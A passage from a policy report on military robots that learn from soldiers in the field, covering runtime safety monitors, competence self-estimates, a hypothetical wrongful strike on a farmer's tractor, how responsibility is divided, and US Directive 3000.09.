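where v is the robot's speed, t the delay before it brakes, b its braking rate and e the possible error in its position. At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, braking at 1 metre per second squared and a position error of half a metre, this is 3.1 metres. If buildings disturb the GPS signal and the error grows to 3 metres, the distance rises to 5.6 metres, and the monitor might stop the robot on an ordinary village street.

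The advantage for a machine that learns is that the parts engineers verify, the monitor and the simple controller, do not change. The machine stays inside its boundary whatever the sergeant teaches it, as long as the brakes and the position estimate are as good as the engineers assumed. Both programs need to be simple because, as Ellis and colleagues note, mathematical proof becomes difficult as the number of possible situations grows.

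A fixed limit has to be something the machine can measure, so it can't depend on recognising civilians. The machine also needs a safe response when it reaches the limit. Braking is safe on a training ground but may get the robot destroyed in the open under fire. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so the X-62A's limit-checking software returns control to the ordinary flight system.

The research agency DARPA had teams test such methods on air, land and underwater vehicles in its Assured Autonomy program. DARPA (2020) reported "early signs of progress" after 18 months. This is encouraging, but DARPA was judging a program it sponsored. In service, the monitor's takeovers would be useful evidence. If a robot's monitor intervenes once a week before a lesson and ten times a day after it, the unit should suspect the lesson even if nothing has crashed.

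### Robots that estimate their own competence

In July 2020 the U.S. Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Austin began a three-year project in which unarmed robots would learn from demonstrations. According to the U.S. Army's *Army robots get driver education for difficult tasks* (2020), the robots would continually update, as they learned, a numerical estimate of how well they could perform the new behaviour. That estimate would provide some of the evidence for approving a lesson.

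Craig Lennon, an Army researcher, gave the example of a robot that has never crossed a river with its current load. While rehearsing a mission, a soldier finds a river in a friendly area and drives the robot across by remote control. The soldier repeats this until the system can give assurance that it has learned to cross safely, then takes the robot on the mission. The article expressed the hope that robots could learn this way "without coming home again to be checked". In Lennon's example, nobody outside the unit checks what the robot has learned, so a great deal depends on the robot's own estimate of whether it can cross safely.

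The early results were modest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with High-Level Task Information (Year 1)* (Lennon, 2021) describes what appears to be the project's first year. Drivers rarely demonstrate bad terrain, so a robot that learns only from demonstrations can't tell ground the driver merely dislikes from ground that is dangerous. The researchers therefore combined demonstrations with written rules. This worked on small grids but was unreliable in a simulation of Camp Lejeune, which might need a grid of 250 by 250 cells. They also tried a neural network that learned its own terrain features, but it needed between 2,000 and 10,000 examples, far more than a soldier could provide, and they gave it up.

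The work was later extended to a real vehicle, but without a soldier as the teacher. Neary, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, divided a Warthog robot's route around a building into stretches. The robot learned each stretch by trial and error in a simple simulation, and the researchers estimated its success rate from 100 simulated runs. They wanted a success rate of at least 95% for the whole route.

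| Stretch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at first | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 97% | 86% |
| After more training on stretch 5 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 95% |

The last column is the product of the other six. The final figure only just reaches the target, and the true success rate for the route could easily be lower, because 100 runs without a failure on a stretch are compatible with a 3% failure rate. Still, four runs by the real robot closely matched five runs in a more detailed simulation.

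Neary and colleagues then blocked the route with a barricade and added it to the simulation. The estimate for one stretch fell to zero, and the software planned a route around the other side of the building. After training on the new stretches, the robot completed this route five times out of five in the detailed simulation. The real vehicle failed because it could never turn to the required heading on one stretch. Loose gravel was probably the cause, and the simulation had left it out, so the estimate for that stretch had been badly wrong. The researchers allowed a gentler turn and retrained three stretches, after which the robot completed the route consistently. Because the task was divided into stretches, they didn't have to retrain the rest.

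UT Austin's undated account lists two completed projects. One modelled the limits of what a robot can sense, and the other was the method of dividing a task into parts. So the collaboration produced useful estimates of a robot's competence at behaviour learned in simulation, which researchers calculated before the robot drove. These results do not include the robot promised in 2020, which would learn from a soldier and keep revising its own estimate in the field.

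Other researchers have worked on parts of that idea. *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020) describes a robot that asks a person about its competence in unfamiliar surroundings. On real data, it learned that it was competent in corridors but not in laboratory rooms, and applied the answer to other corridors. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023), Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir have the robot reassess its chances when its observations depart from its predictions. Their method, which they tried in a simulated delivery task, might have caught the gravel problem after the first bad turn. Israelsen and Ahmed point out in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) that a robot's confidence is useful only if it accurately reflects how well its models and data fit the task.

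To check that condition, testers would collect all the tasks for which the robot predicted a 90% chance of success and see whether it succeeded at about 90% of them. This takes many attempts, because a robot that fails one river crossing in four would still complete five in a row nearly a quarter of the time.

### Why not simply freeze everything?

Soldiers meet situations that nobody at headquarters planned for, and a frozen machine can't be taught to deal with them. An enemy can disguise its tanks within hours. Jamming can cut the link needed to send out recordings for retraining and receive a new version. Lennon adds that damage may stop a robot's old behaviours from working, and a soldier standing beside it could show it how to move on three good wheels. The U.S. Navy's mine-hunting contractor claims that central retraining takes a few days, but even that would be too long in these cases.

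Supporters of freezing can answer that soldiers could instead drive a damaged robot by hand, narrow its mission parameters or use a different weapon. Lost links also hinder approved field learning, unless the unit has an approver and a set of test cases with it. An enemy that adapts will also adapt to the learning, for instance by parking decoys where soldiers are likely to mark them.

Freezing learning keeps test results and legal reviews applicable to the software that soldiers use. It also keeps operators' experience relevant and makes it clear after an accident who last changed the machine. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that repeatedly tuning a weapon to one narrow setting may make it worse in places that its original training covered but where nobody tested it again.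 They also argue that certification procedures designed for conventional weapons offer few standards for AI. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, had similar doubts about continually certifying that a learning system stays within its intended use.

But a weapon with frozen software can still perform worse when the battlefield changes, for instance when fighters switch to farm vehicles. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list declining performance after deployment among the risks of military AI. The army knows exactly which version it has, but its old tests no longer match conditions in the field.

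On present evidence, armies have good reason to freeze targeting software in the field and retrain it centrally. The successful experiments in field teaching involve driving, where a soldier can see within minutes that a robot has left the road, but a targeting error may be visible only after the attack, if at all. Field learning is easier to justify for unarmed robots, because a few lessons can be useful and a monitor can contain much of the damage. During a mission, it seems best to let the robot adjust only quantities such as wheel grip on mud, where it can soon check whether the new value is right.

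### Movement decides what the weapon meets

Loose rules for learning navigation and strict ones for targeting are reasonable for an unarmed robot that carries supplies. But if a robot flags or attacks vehicles, what it learns about driving can increase the number of mistakes it makes, even if its targeting software stays the same.

Suppose a robot's software wrongly flags 1% of the civilian vehicles it sees. On the main road the robot passes five of them per trip, so on average it raises one false flag every 20 trips. A driving lesson then teaches it to take a covered route behind the houses, past a market with 100 parked vehicles, and it raises one false flag per trip. If walls and hedges also hide parts of the vehicles and the error rate rises to 3%, it raises three per trip, 60 times as many as on the main road.

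Learning can also reduce the time an operator has to make a decision. A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 40 metres in the 20 seconds an operator might need to judge a vehicle. If it learns to move twice as fast, it travels 80 metres and may reach the vehicle before the operator has decided.

Looser rules for movement are therefore safe only under the conditions in which testers examined the targeting: the kinds of place, viewing angles, distances and speeds. Within those conditions, a unit could approve a new route by itself. A lesson that takes the robot outside them should count as a change to targeting, even if it changes only the terrain weights. Engineers could also have the robot switch off its flags whenever it leaves those conditions.

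### The sergeant's lesson, from first run to fleet release

Under approved field learning, the sergeant's 20 runs might go as follows, in an invented timetable.

Before the first run, the company commander allows the sergeant to teach one robot to follow covered routes, in one training area, for a week. The sergeant may also mark vehicles. The unit's software stores those marks for the central office but can't use them to change what the robot flags.

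The runs take two days. After each one, the sergeant records a spoken reason for any unusual decision, such as ignoring the truck because it stood beside a school. A second soldier reviews the runs and removes run seven, in which the sergeant steered around a flooded ditch, so that the robot won't learn to avoid ditches. A technician trains a driving policy on the other 19 runs and records where the policy came from.

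On the third day the new policy runs in simulation and then in a shadow trial. On the fourth it drives the robot on a closed course, along routes the sergeant didn't choose, with the monitor on. In 40 runs the monitor takes over four times, always at the same gate, where the robot cuts the corner. The sergeant gives two more lessons at the gate. These produce a new version, so the testing starts again, and on the sixth day the robot completes 40 runs without a takeover. That only puts the rate of takeovers below about 7%. The battalion's robotics officer, who has to approve the lesson, accepts this because the robot stops in a takeover rather than crashing.

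The testers also check how the old flagging software performs on the new routes. From the road it wrongly flagged one civilian vehicle in 200, but from behind the hedges it wrongly flags six in 200. The officer approves the driving policy on the condition that the robots switch off flagging on covered routes. One robot uses the policy for three days, then three robots use it for another three days, and then the technician copies it to all 12. Every operator receives a note about the new routes and the missing flags. Each robot keeps the previous version, and the new one expires at midnight each day unless the robot's operator renews it.

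Meanwhile the central office has trained a separate flagging model on the sergeant's marks and run it in a shadow trial on the 12 robots. In one day its flags differ from the old model's on 19 vehicles. People who haven't seen the sergeant's marks find that 12 are military trucks the old model missed and seven are green tractors. The office rejects the model and asks for more runs, this time past tractors. The unit has its covered routes after two weeks, but a new flagging model will need further tests and a legal review.

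A few days after the release, it rains, and three robots drive into flooded ditches and stall. The battalion restores the previous version on 11 robots by radio. The twelfth is out of contact and keeps the new version until midnight. Investigators find in the version record that the second soldier had removed the only run in which the sergeant went around water.

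## Who answers for harm caused by a learned behaviour?

The three robots that stalled in flooded ditches hurt nobody, so the battalion only had to find out what went wrong and fix it. If a taught weapon kills a civilian, the victim's family and perhaps a court will also want to know who is to blame. Several people shape a learned behaviour, and none of them may have foreseen it. Most of the debate about blame concerns weapons, but an influential early argument used civilian machines as examples.

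### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) begins *The responsibility gap* with how people ordinarily assign blame for harm caused by machines. An operator who learns from the manual what a device will do, and uses it accordingly, accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle used in the normal way burns down a house, the user is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. In each case, the person to blame is the one who had control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.

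Matthias then imagines a rover on Mars that films the ground it crosses and stores each image with an estimate of how hard the crossing was. When it meets similar-looking ground, it uses the estimate to choose a route, and one day it drives into a hole. No operator steered it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. The argument has three steps:

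1. It is just to blame people only for what they could control.
2. If a machine keeps learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Therefore nobody has enough control over some of its actions to deserve the blame for them.

The second step fits the rover better than the sergeant's 12 robots, because the rover had no teacher. The sergeant chose what to show the robots, and other people reviewed the runs and approved the result. Matthias rejects having an expert check a machine's decisions, because people build such machines for places where no expert is available. But an army can have experts check a lesson before release, even if none will be present when the robot applies it.

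The third step is also open to challenge. A driver with worn brakes can't predict which pedestrian the car will hit, but is still to blame for driving it. Matthias anticipates a similar objection and replies that knowing 97% of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a given lift will, so statistics can't settle who is responsible. But an officer can use statistics to judge how much risk a weapon creates, and people often answer for risks they knowingly impose on others. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings.

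Being able to identify who taught the system therefore only partly closes the responsibility gap, because the sergeant knows which vehicles the lesson included but not what rule the software learned from them.

### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, holds that someone must be able to answer for each death in war, because killing people when nobody can answer for it treats them like vermin, and because their relatives are entitled to know why they died and who was responsible. Sometimes nobody will be to blame for an accidental death, but Sparrow considers a weapon unethical if this is typical of the deaths it causes.

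Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It isn't fair to blame its programmers for choices it made based on its own experience, any more than it is to blame parents for what their grown-up children do. Its commander accepted a risk, like an artillery officer who knows that shells may land off target. But the more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Nobody can punish the aircraft either, because it can't suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions without being fully responsible for them.

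Unlike adult children, the sergeant's robots have no purposes of their own, and the army can test them, restore an earlier version or switch them off. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of his time were comparable to artillery. That comparison assumes that gunners know roughly how widely their shells scatter. If the scatter changed every week and nobody measured it, an officer who ordered the guns to fire would be accepting an unknown risk. The commander of a weapon that learns accepts the same kind of risk unless someone measures its errors after each update.

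Sparrow also doubts that human approval settles who is responsible. He describes a fighter pilot who relies on software to tell friends from enemies. If the software is wrong, the pilot makes the final decision based on a mistake by someone else or by the software. The soldier who accepts or refuses the seventh robot's flags depends on the sergeant's update in the same way.

### Agreeing to answer in advance

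In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can solve the problem because it already distributes responsibility among its members. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the United States similarly argues in Geneva that accountability stays with commanders, operators and the people who design or approve a weapon. The US position identifies who could be held responsible, but not how much each should answer for.

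Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person could accept responsibility for a machine's actions beforehand, as a condition of holding a prestigious office, even with no other link to those actions. This would give victims' relatives someone to question and make it harder for an organisation to shift blame from person to person. But a promise can't make an officer guilty of a later killing that the officer could not have prevented. If the weapon learns, the officer would also be promising to answer for versions that did not yet exist. It would be fairer to renew the agreement with each update, after the officer has seen the test results and had a chance to refuse.

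### Command responsibility and state responsibility

Commanders answer for their own orders, and under the doctrine of command responsibility they can also answer for crimes they did not order. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I require them to prevent and suppress breaches by people under their control. To convict a commander on this basis, a prosecutor generally has to prove that:

- a subordinate committed a crime or was about to
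- the commander knew about it, or had information that should have made it clear
- the commander failed to take feasible measures to prevent or punish it.

The doctrine of command responsibility would fit a commander who learned that a sergeant was deliberately marking civilian cars as targets and did nothing. It fits an innocent error badly, because a robot can't commit a crime, and if the soldier who approved the attack made an honest mistake, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent.

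A state can be responsible for harm even if no individual is found guilty. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain that a state is responsible for violations of international humanitarian law that its agents, including soldiers, commit through action or omission. A private developer's conduct counts as the state's if the developer acts on the state's instructions or under its control, or if the state adopts the conduct as its own. If a state buys a weapon from an independent company and never reviews it, the state is responsible for failing to review it, not for the company's mistakes.

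A state that gives an ally a policy taught by its own soldiers could also be responsible if it knowingly helped the ally violate the law. Lawyers disagree about whether it must also have intended to help.

These rules are hard to enforce. Many of a state's duties, such as training its forces in the law, require effort rather than a particular result, so a lawyer must show that the state did less than it reasonably could. The secrecy around weapons reviews makes this harder. Bo and colleagues add that other states rarely bring a claim over such a failure alone, because it doesn't injure them directly.

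### How harm can leave nobody guilty

War crimes usually require intent or knowledge. Bo and colleagues give two clear cases, in which someone develops or uses an autonomous weapon either intending to attack civilians or knowing that it will cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk) is enough. The crime of indiscriminate attack has no agreed international definition, and failing to take precautions breaches IHL but is not in itself a war crime. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* quotes a warning that the people who program and deploy an autonomous weapon may lack the required knowledge or intent because the weapon selects its own targets.

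The 12 robots show why knowing an error rate may not count as guilty knowledge. Suppose they are armed and attack only when an operator approves. Each passes ten civilian vehicles an hour for eight hours a day. They wrongly flag one in 200, and operators wrongly accept one in 50 of those flags. The expected number of wrongful attacks per day is

12 × 10 × 8 × 1/200 × 1/50 = 0.096

or about one every ten days. A commander who knows these figures can be 94% sure that there will be at least one such attack within 30 days. But for each attack, the commander and the operator honestly believe that the target is military. A criminal court looks at the particular attack, and an honest mistake about the facts usually defeats the charge. If predicting some mistakes were enough for guilt, nearly every wartime commander would be a criminal. The state may still be responsible, because a court can find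 that it failed to take feasible precautions without finding that anyone meant to harm civilians.

Ordinary weapons can also cause harm for which no one is criminally charged. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a building that the Taliban had reportedly seized. The attack killed 42 people. The U.S. military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, saying that the attack was unintentional and so not a war crime. Learning can make such cases harder to investigate, because the mistakes behind a learned behaviour may be months old and involve people who never met, whereas those at Kunduz happened mostly within a few hours.

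### The tractor

In the earlier timetable for the sergeant's lesson, the central office rejected a new flagging model because it flagged seven green tractors in a one-day trial. Suppose instead the trial is in winter. The old and new models disagree on 13 vehicles, of which 12 are military trucks that the old model missed and one is a tractor. An official approves the new model and sends every company commander a note saying it may flag some farm machinery. In April, the seventh robot, now armed, flags a green tractor half hidden by a hedge and reports 94% confidence. The operator looks at the image for 12 seconds, then approves the attack, which kills the farmer.

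#### The sergeant

The sergeant marked only military trucks and never passed a tractor during the runs. The controller did not show that the software had learned to flag green vehicles on roads. The sergeant could have driven past some farms, but only if someone had explained that the robot needed examples of vehicles it should not flag.

A teacher owes the army honest and lawful marks, reasons for unusual decisions, and a warning about obvious gaps, such as a lack of farm traffic in the training runs. The army owes the teacher training in how robots generalise and a way to see what the robot has learned, such as the screen that helped beginners in Sena and Howard's study. If the army provided neither, the sergeant caused part of the error but deserves little blame for it.

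Other facts would change this judgement. Marking vehicles without looking at them properly would be negligent, and the army could discipline the sergeant for it. If the sergeant marked civilian cars so that the robots would attack them, neither the weeks between the lesson and the attack nor the operator's innocence would be an excuse, because courts can convict people of crimes they commit through others. A soldier who grabbed the controls to avoid a crash, without knowing that the robot would learn from it, has no special duties as a teacher. The people who decided that the robot should learn from emergency takeovers should answer for what it learned from those takeovers.

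The people who taught, tested and released the robot bear more of the responsibility for the harm it causes than an instructor bears for a badly trained recruit. The army expects the recruit to judge each target afresh, which the robot can't do.

#### The operator

The operator saw part of a green vehicle, a high confidence score and a message that the software had changed. The company commander had received the note about farm machinery but had not passed it on. The operator could have rejected the flag or moved the robot for a better view, and had a duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. Whether 12 seconds was enough depends on how clear the image was, whether the vehicle posed a threat and how many other flags were waiting. An honest but careless mistake could lead to discipline, but probably not to a conviction for a war crime.

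#### The commander

The commander read the note in winter, when it hardly mattered, and sent the robots onto farm roads in spring without passing the note on. The commander could have kept them away from farms, required a second view of every flagged vehicle or at least warned the operators. Choosing where and when to use a weapon is the commander's job, so the commander's responsibility for this failure doesn't depend on the doctrine of command responsibility. The failure would be much more serious if operators had already reported false flags on tractors.

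#### The approver

The official who approved the update had the clearest warning. One of the 13 disagreements was over a tractor, the only one that passed the robots that day, so the new model had flagged every tractor it saw. The official never asked how many tractors had passed, and without that number the error looks like a small problem. The official could have ordered a test with ten tractors or told commanders not to use the model near farms.

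Someone who certifies an update has a duty to tell commanders what the tests did and did not cover. On these facts, the approver probably deserves more blame than the operator but may be harder to hold criminally liable. Bo and colleagues say it is unclear when people who help develop or acquire a weapon can count as participants in a war crime that someone else commits with it.

#### The developer

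The developer knew that learning software can pick up accidental features, but could not have known about tractors, because the sergeant's lessons came after delivery. Sparrow argues that makers who disclose a weapon's limitations pass responsibility to the people who use it. That seems fair only if the disclosure is specific enough to act on. The commander would not have known to avoid farms from a warning that the robot may misidentify vehicles. The developer of a weapon that others will teach also owes the army tools for finding these faults, such as software that prompts the teacher for counterexamples.

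#### The state

The state answers for the conduct of its soldiers and officials, and it should have tested and legally reviewed the new version. It owes the family an investigation, and compensation if it violated international humanitarian law. But a mistaken attack isn't always a violation. If everyone took all feasible precautions, the farmer's death could be a lawful accident, and any payment to the family would be voluntary.

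Bo and colleagues report that lawyers disagree about whether one person, such as the commander, must make the legal judgements behind an attack, or whether the chain of command can share them. The answer could decide the case. If the commander alone must make them, the state can argue that a vague note gave too little warning. If the chain shares them, what the approver saw in the trial should also count, and the state would struggle to claim that it took every feasible precaution.

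### Why the operator may get the blame

A recording shows the operator pressing the button, but the approver's mistake happened months earlier in an office and is much less visible. When an automated system fails, the person nearest to the failure can take the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, because the blamed person protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

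Requiring human approval for every attack can make it harder to assign responsibility fairly. Amoroso and Tamburrini call the person who must be able to answer for a violation an "accountability attractor", but that person can be blamed without having had the time or information to prevent the harm.

Reports about Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to identify possible human targets in Gaza, show how this could happen on a large scale. According to a 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, personnel reportedly approved its recommendations after 20 seconds. The Israeli military rejects the published figures and says its systems assist human analysts without replacing them. If the reports are accurate, punishing only the people who approved the recommendations would overlook whoever set that pace.

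To test whether blaming the operator is fair, investigators could mix the tractor image with ordinary flags and show them to 20 other trained operators, with the same screen and the same 12 seconds for each. If 17 approved the attack, almost any trained operator would probably have made the same mistake, and the main fault would lie with the people who designed, released and deployed the system. If only two approved it, the operator would have more to explain. The test can't reproduce the fear and fatigue of combat, so if anything it would make the real operator look worse.

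### What investigators need to know

In the tractor case, responsibility depends mostly on who knew what and when. Investigators can't recover this from the policy, so they need records from each stage.

| Question | Records that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the sergeant teach? | The runs, marks and spoken reasons, the instructions the sergeant received, and any later edits with the editor's name |
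| Which version flagged the tractor? | A checksum stored with the flag, and a working copy of that version |
| What did the approver know? | The test results, the 13 disagreements, the number of tractors in the trial and the reason for release |
| What did the commander know? | The release note, the date the commander opened it, earlier reports of false flags and the mission parameters |
| What did the operator see? | The screen as it appeared, the confidence score, the time available, the other flags waiting and the operator's response |

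Investigators need a recording of the operator's screen because the robot's camera may have stored a sharp image while a weak radio link delivered a blurred one. An investigator who watches only the robot's own video will wonder how the operator could have missed the steering wheel and the farmer.

Some of the safety measures in the sergeant's timetable could destroy evidence. A unit that restores an earlier version of the robot's policy after an accident, or lets the new one expire at midnight, may erase the version that caused the death. The robot should save a protected copy before it changes back. Someone outside the unit should hold the copy and the logs, since the people under investigation would otherwise control the evidence.

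With the right version of the policy, investigators can replay the tractor image and see whether the policy flags it again. They can also retrain the policy with and without the sergeant's marks, though they would need to do each several times because training is partly random. If nine of ten policies trained with the marks flag the tractor, and only one of ten trained without them does, the marks very probably contributed. Removing one run at a time could mislead investigators, because the 20 runs were so similar that the other 19 may be enough to teach the same mistake.

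Bo and colleagues expect digital logs and audits to help investigators trace an unlawful attack to the people behind it, but they say the practical effects are not well understood. If nobody had the understanding that the tracing condition requires, investigators can learn this from the logs, but the condition is still unmet.

### A framework for institutions and procedures for units

Records are of little use if nobody has the authority to ask for them. The Dutch researcher Ilse Verdiesen and her colleagues define accountability as a duty to explain one's conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Their framework for overseeing autonomous weapons has three layers: the technology, the people who work with it, and the institutions that supervise them. They examine each layer before, during and after the weapon's use, which gives nine places to look for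 missing controls.

Accountability can fail in any layer. The reasons for the machine's decision may be impossible to retrieve. The information may exist, but the operator may lack the training to interpret it. Or there may be no institution that requires anyone to explain what happened. The framework's clearest gap is in the institutional layer, where Verdiesen and her colleagues found no process for overseeing a weapon while it operates. This gap matters more for weapons that learn, because teaching and updates continue throughout their use. Supervisors who review such a weapon only before deployment and after an accident could miss everything it learned in between.

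The article on The Cove works at a much smaller scale. It imagines a commander with 90 seconds to decide on a target that an ally's software has recommended, and a legal adviser with only 30 seconds to give advice. It offers five procedures as examples for units to adapt:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identifier and where the data came from, and the commander acknowledges each item.
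- The unit flags recommendations from models with doubtful data or a recent update. The flag doesn't stop the strike, but it changes the paperwork and can trigger a review.
- A second person with authority must approve strikes above a set level of risk.
- The legal adviser asks five prepared questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the software.
- The unit records the model, its confidence and the checks made, and higher headquarters looks for patterns across these records.

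The article is about software that recommends targets, not robots taught by soldiers, and gives no evidence that the procedures work. The procedures would produce several of the records in the table, and a unit could try them without waiting for new institutions. But they leave out the teacher and the approver. A commander who has acknowledged every item aloud will also be easier to blame, even if none revealed the fault. Verdiesen and her colleagues point out that a proper institutional setting can protect people at lower levels from blame for decisions made above them.

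In the tractor case, the flag for recent updates would probably have expired by April, and the confidence score would have been falsely reassuring. The legal adviser's question about independent evidence might have stopped the attack if there had been time to ask it. The simplest improvement would be to attach known faults to the model's identifier, so that the operator sees the warning about farm machinery with every flag.

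## What do the United States' rules require, and how are they changing?

If the 12 robots had belonged to the U.S. Army and carried weapons, the official who approved the tractor update would have had to follow Directive 3000.09. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the current version in January 2023, replacing one from 2012. The directive is government policy rather than law, so the Defense Department can rewrite it without Congress's approval. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update, and a Senate committee voted to put much of the directive into law.

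### Which robots the directive leaves out

The U.S. Department of Defense directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, lethal or non-lethal, from design through use. This includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or unarmed platforms.

The last exclusion covers most of the American machines publicly reported to learn from their operators or from field data, such as the Army's road-following robots and the Navy's mine-hunting drones. The directive doesn't limit what soldiers may teach these machines or require any test of the result. The department's 2020 AI principles still apply to them, and call for testing throughout a system's life and a way to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. But the principles are only five short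 paragraphs and don't make anyone in particular responsible for checking an update.

| If the 12 robots | Does the directive apply? | Must senior officials approve them? |
|---|---|---|
| carry supplies or scout, unarmed | No | No |
| are unarmed but send their flags to a gun elsewhere | Not to the robots as platforms, but possibly to the flagging software as part of the gun's weapon system | Possibly, if the gun can attack without an operator selecting the target |
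| are armed, and an operator selects each target | Yes | No |
| are armed, and shoot down drones attacking a base while an operator supervises | Yes | No |
| are armed, and attack the vehicles they flag | Yes | Yes, before development and again before fielding |

A robot can also move from one row to another. Suppose soldiers teach unarmed robots for two years and the Army then mounts guns on them. The directive would now require data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, but nobody had to record the earlier lessons. The Army could avoid this gap by recording, from the start, the lessons given to any robot that might later carry a weapon.

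Targeting software at a headquarters is harder to classify. Just Security points out that in the war in Iran, AI already automated or advised on steps before and after a weapon was fired, which makes definitions based on the weapon itself difficult to apply.

### Human judgment and the senior review

The directive doesn't define "appropriate levels of human judgment", but several provisions make the standard more specific. The operator's screen must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. The armed services must certify that operators have had suitable training, and must periodically review that training so that operators understand what the weapon can and can't do. If a weapon is updated every week but the training is reviewed only once a year, the training could be up to 51 versions out of date.

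Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so the department doesn't aim for the lowest possible risk. The directive gives no number for acceptable levels and lets officials set the thresholds.

Three of those officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that somebody is monitoring changes in the weapon's surroundings, use and "data inputs". A set of new lessons is arguably a data input, although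 the department may have meant only sensor readings.

Some weapons don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they engage only equipment and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

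A weapon could lose its exemption because of what it learns. If a gun that protects a base from drones learned from its operators' corrections to fire at people climbing the fence, it would no longer engage only equipment. Regional commanders must prevent anyone from using or modifying weapons in this way without approval. That requirement works when somebody decides to modify the gun, but here the gun would have changed without anyone making that decision.

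In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but the waiver doesn't cover the separate rule on retesting a weapon after changes. The directive therefore doesn't ban any class of weapon and only requires some to pass more checks. Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no official statement that it hasn't.

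### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, takes the order to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. "Lawful" is a weaker limit than it may sound because the department's directive on autonomous weapons is policy, not law. Soldiers might still be able to lawfully use an autonomous weapon that skipped the senior review the directive requires.

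Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

Similar contract terms could matter for robots that soldiers teach. If a unit retrained a supplier's general model on the sergeant's marks, the supplier might want to forbid using the model for targeting, or at least to test the retrained version. A supplier that has agreed to allow any lawful use can't forbid lawful targeting. A company's veto is a poor substitute for public rules because the company can give it up in the next negotiation, but it was one of the few limits the department couldn't remove by rewriting its own policy.

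### The order to update the directive

On 5 June, Trump signed a memorandum telling agencies to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI in intelligence and warfighting. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported it as an order to speed up adoption. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09, a period that ended on 3 September.

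The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have missed the deadline or finished a text that it hasn't released. Until it publishes one, outsiders can rely only on the 2023 version.

Just Security argues that the directive needs clearer definitions rather than an overhaul. It calls for the department to specify how tightly an operator must define a group of targets, and where AI agents that plan several steps of an operation fit in the directive. For weapons that learn, confirming that an operator's lesson counts as a change to the system would be equally useful, since a unit could otherwise claim that the weapon was only working as designed.

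### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes his argument that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". A team called Project Agincourt is to set up the command within a year. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth said the lesson from Ukraine was that forces need a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", not that one type of drone wins wars.

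Adaptation here mostly means buying, changing and replacing drones quickly, and the announcements don't mention soldiers teaching machines. But a command organised around rapid change would probably also want rapid software updates. In a letter of 19 October, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that they would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the letter gave no date for starting operational testing.

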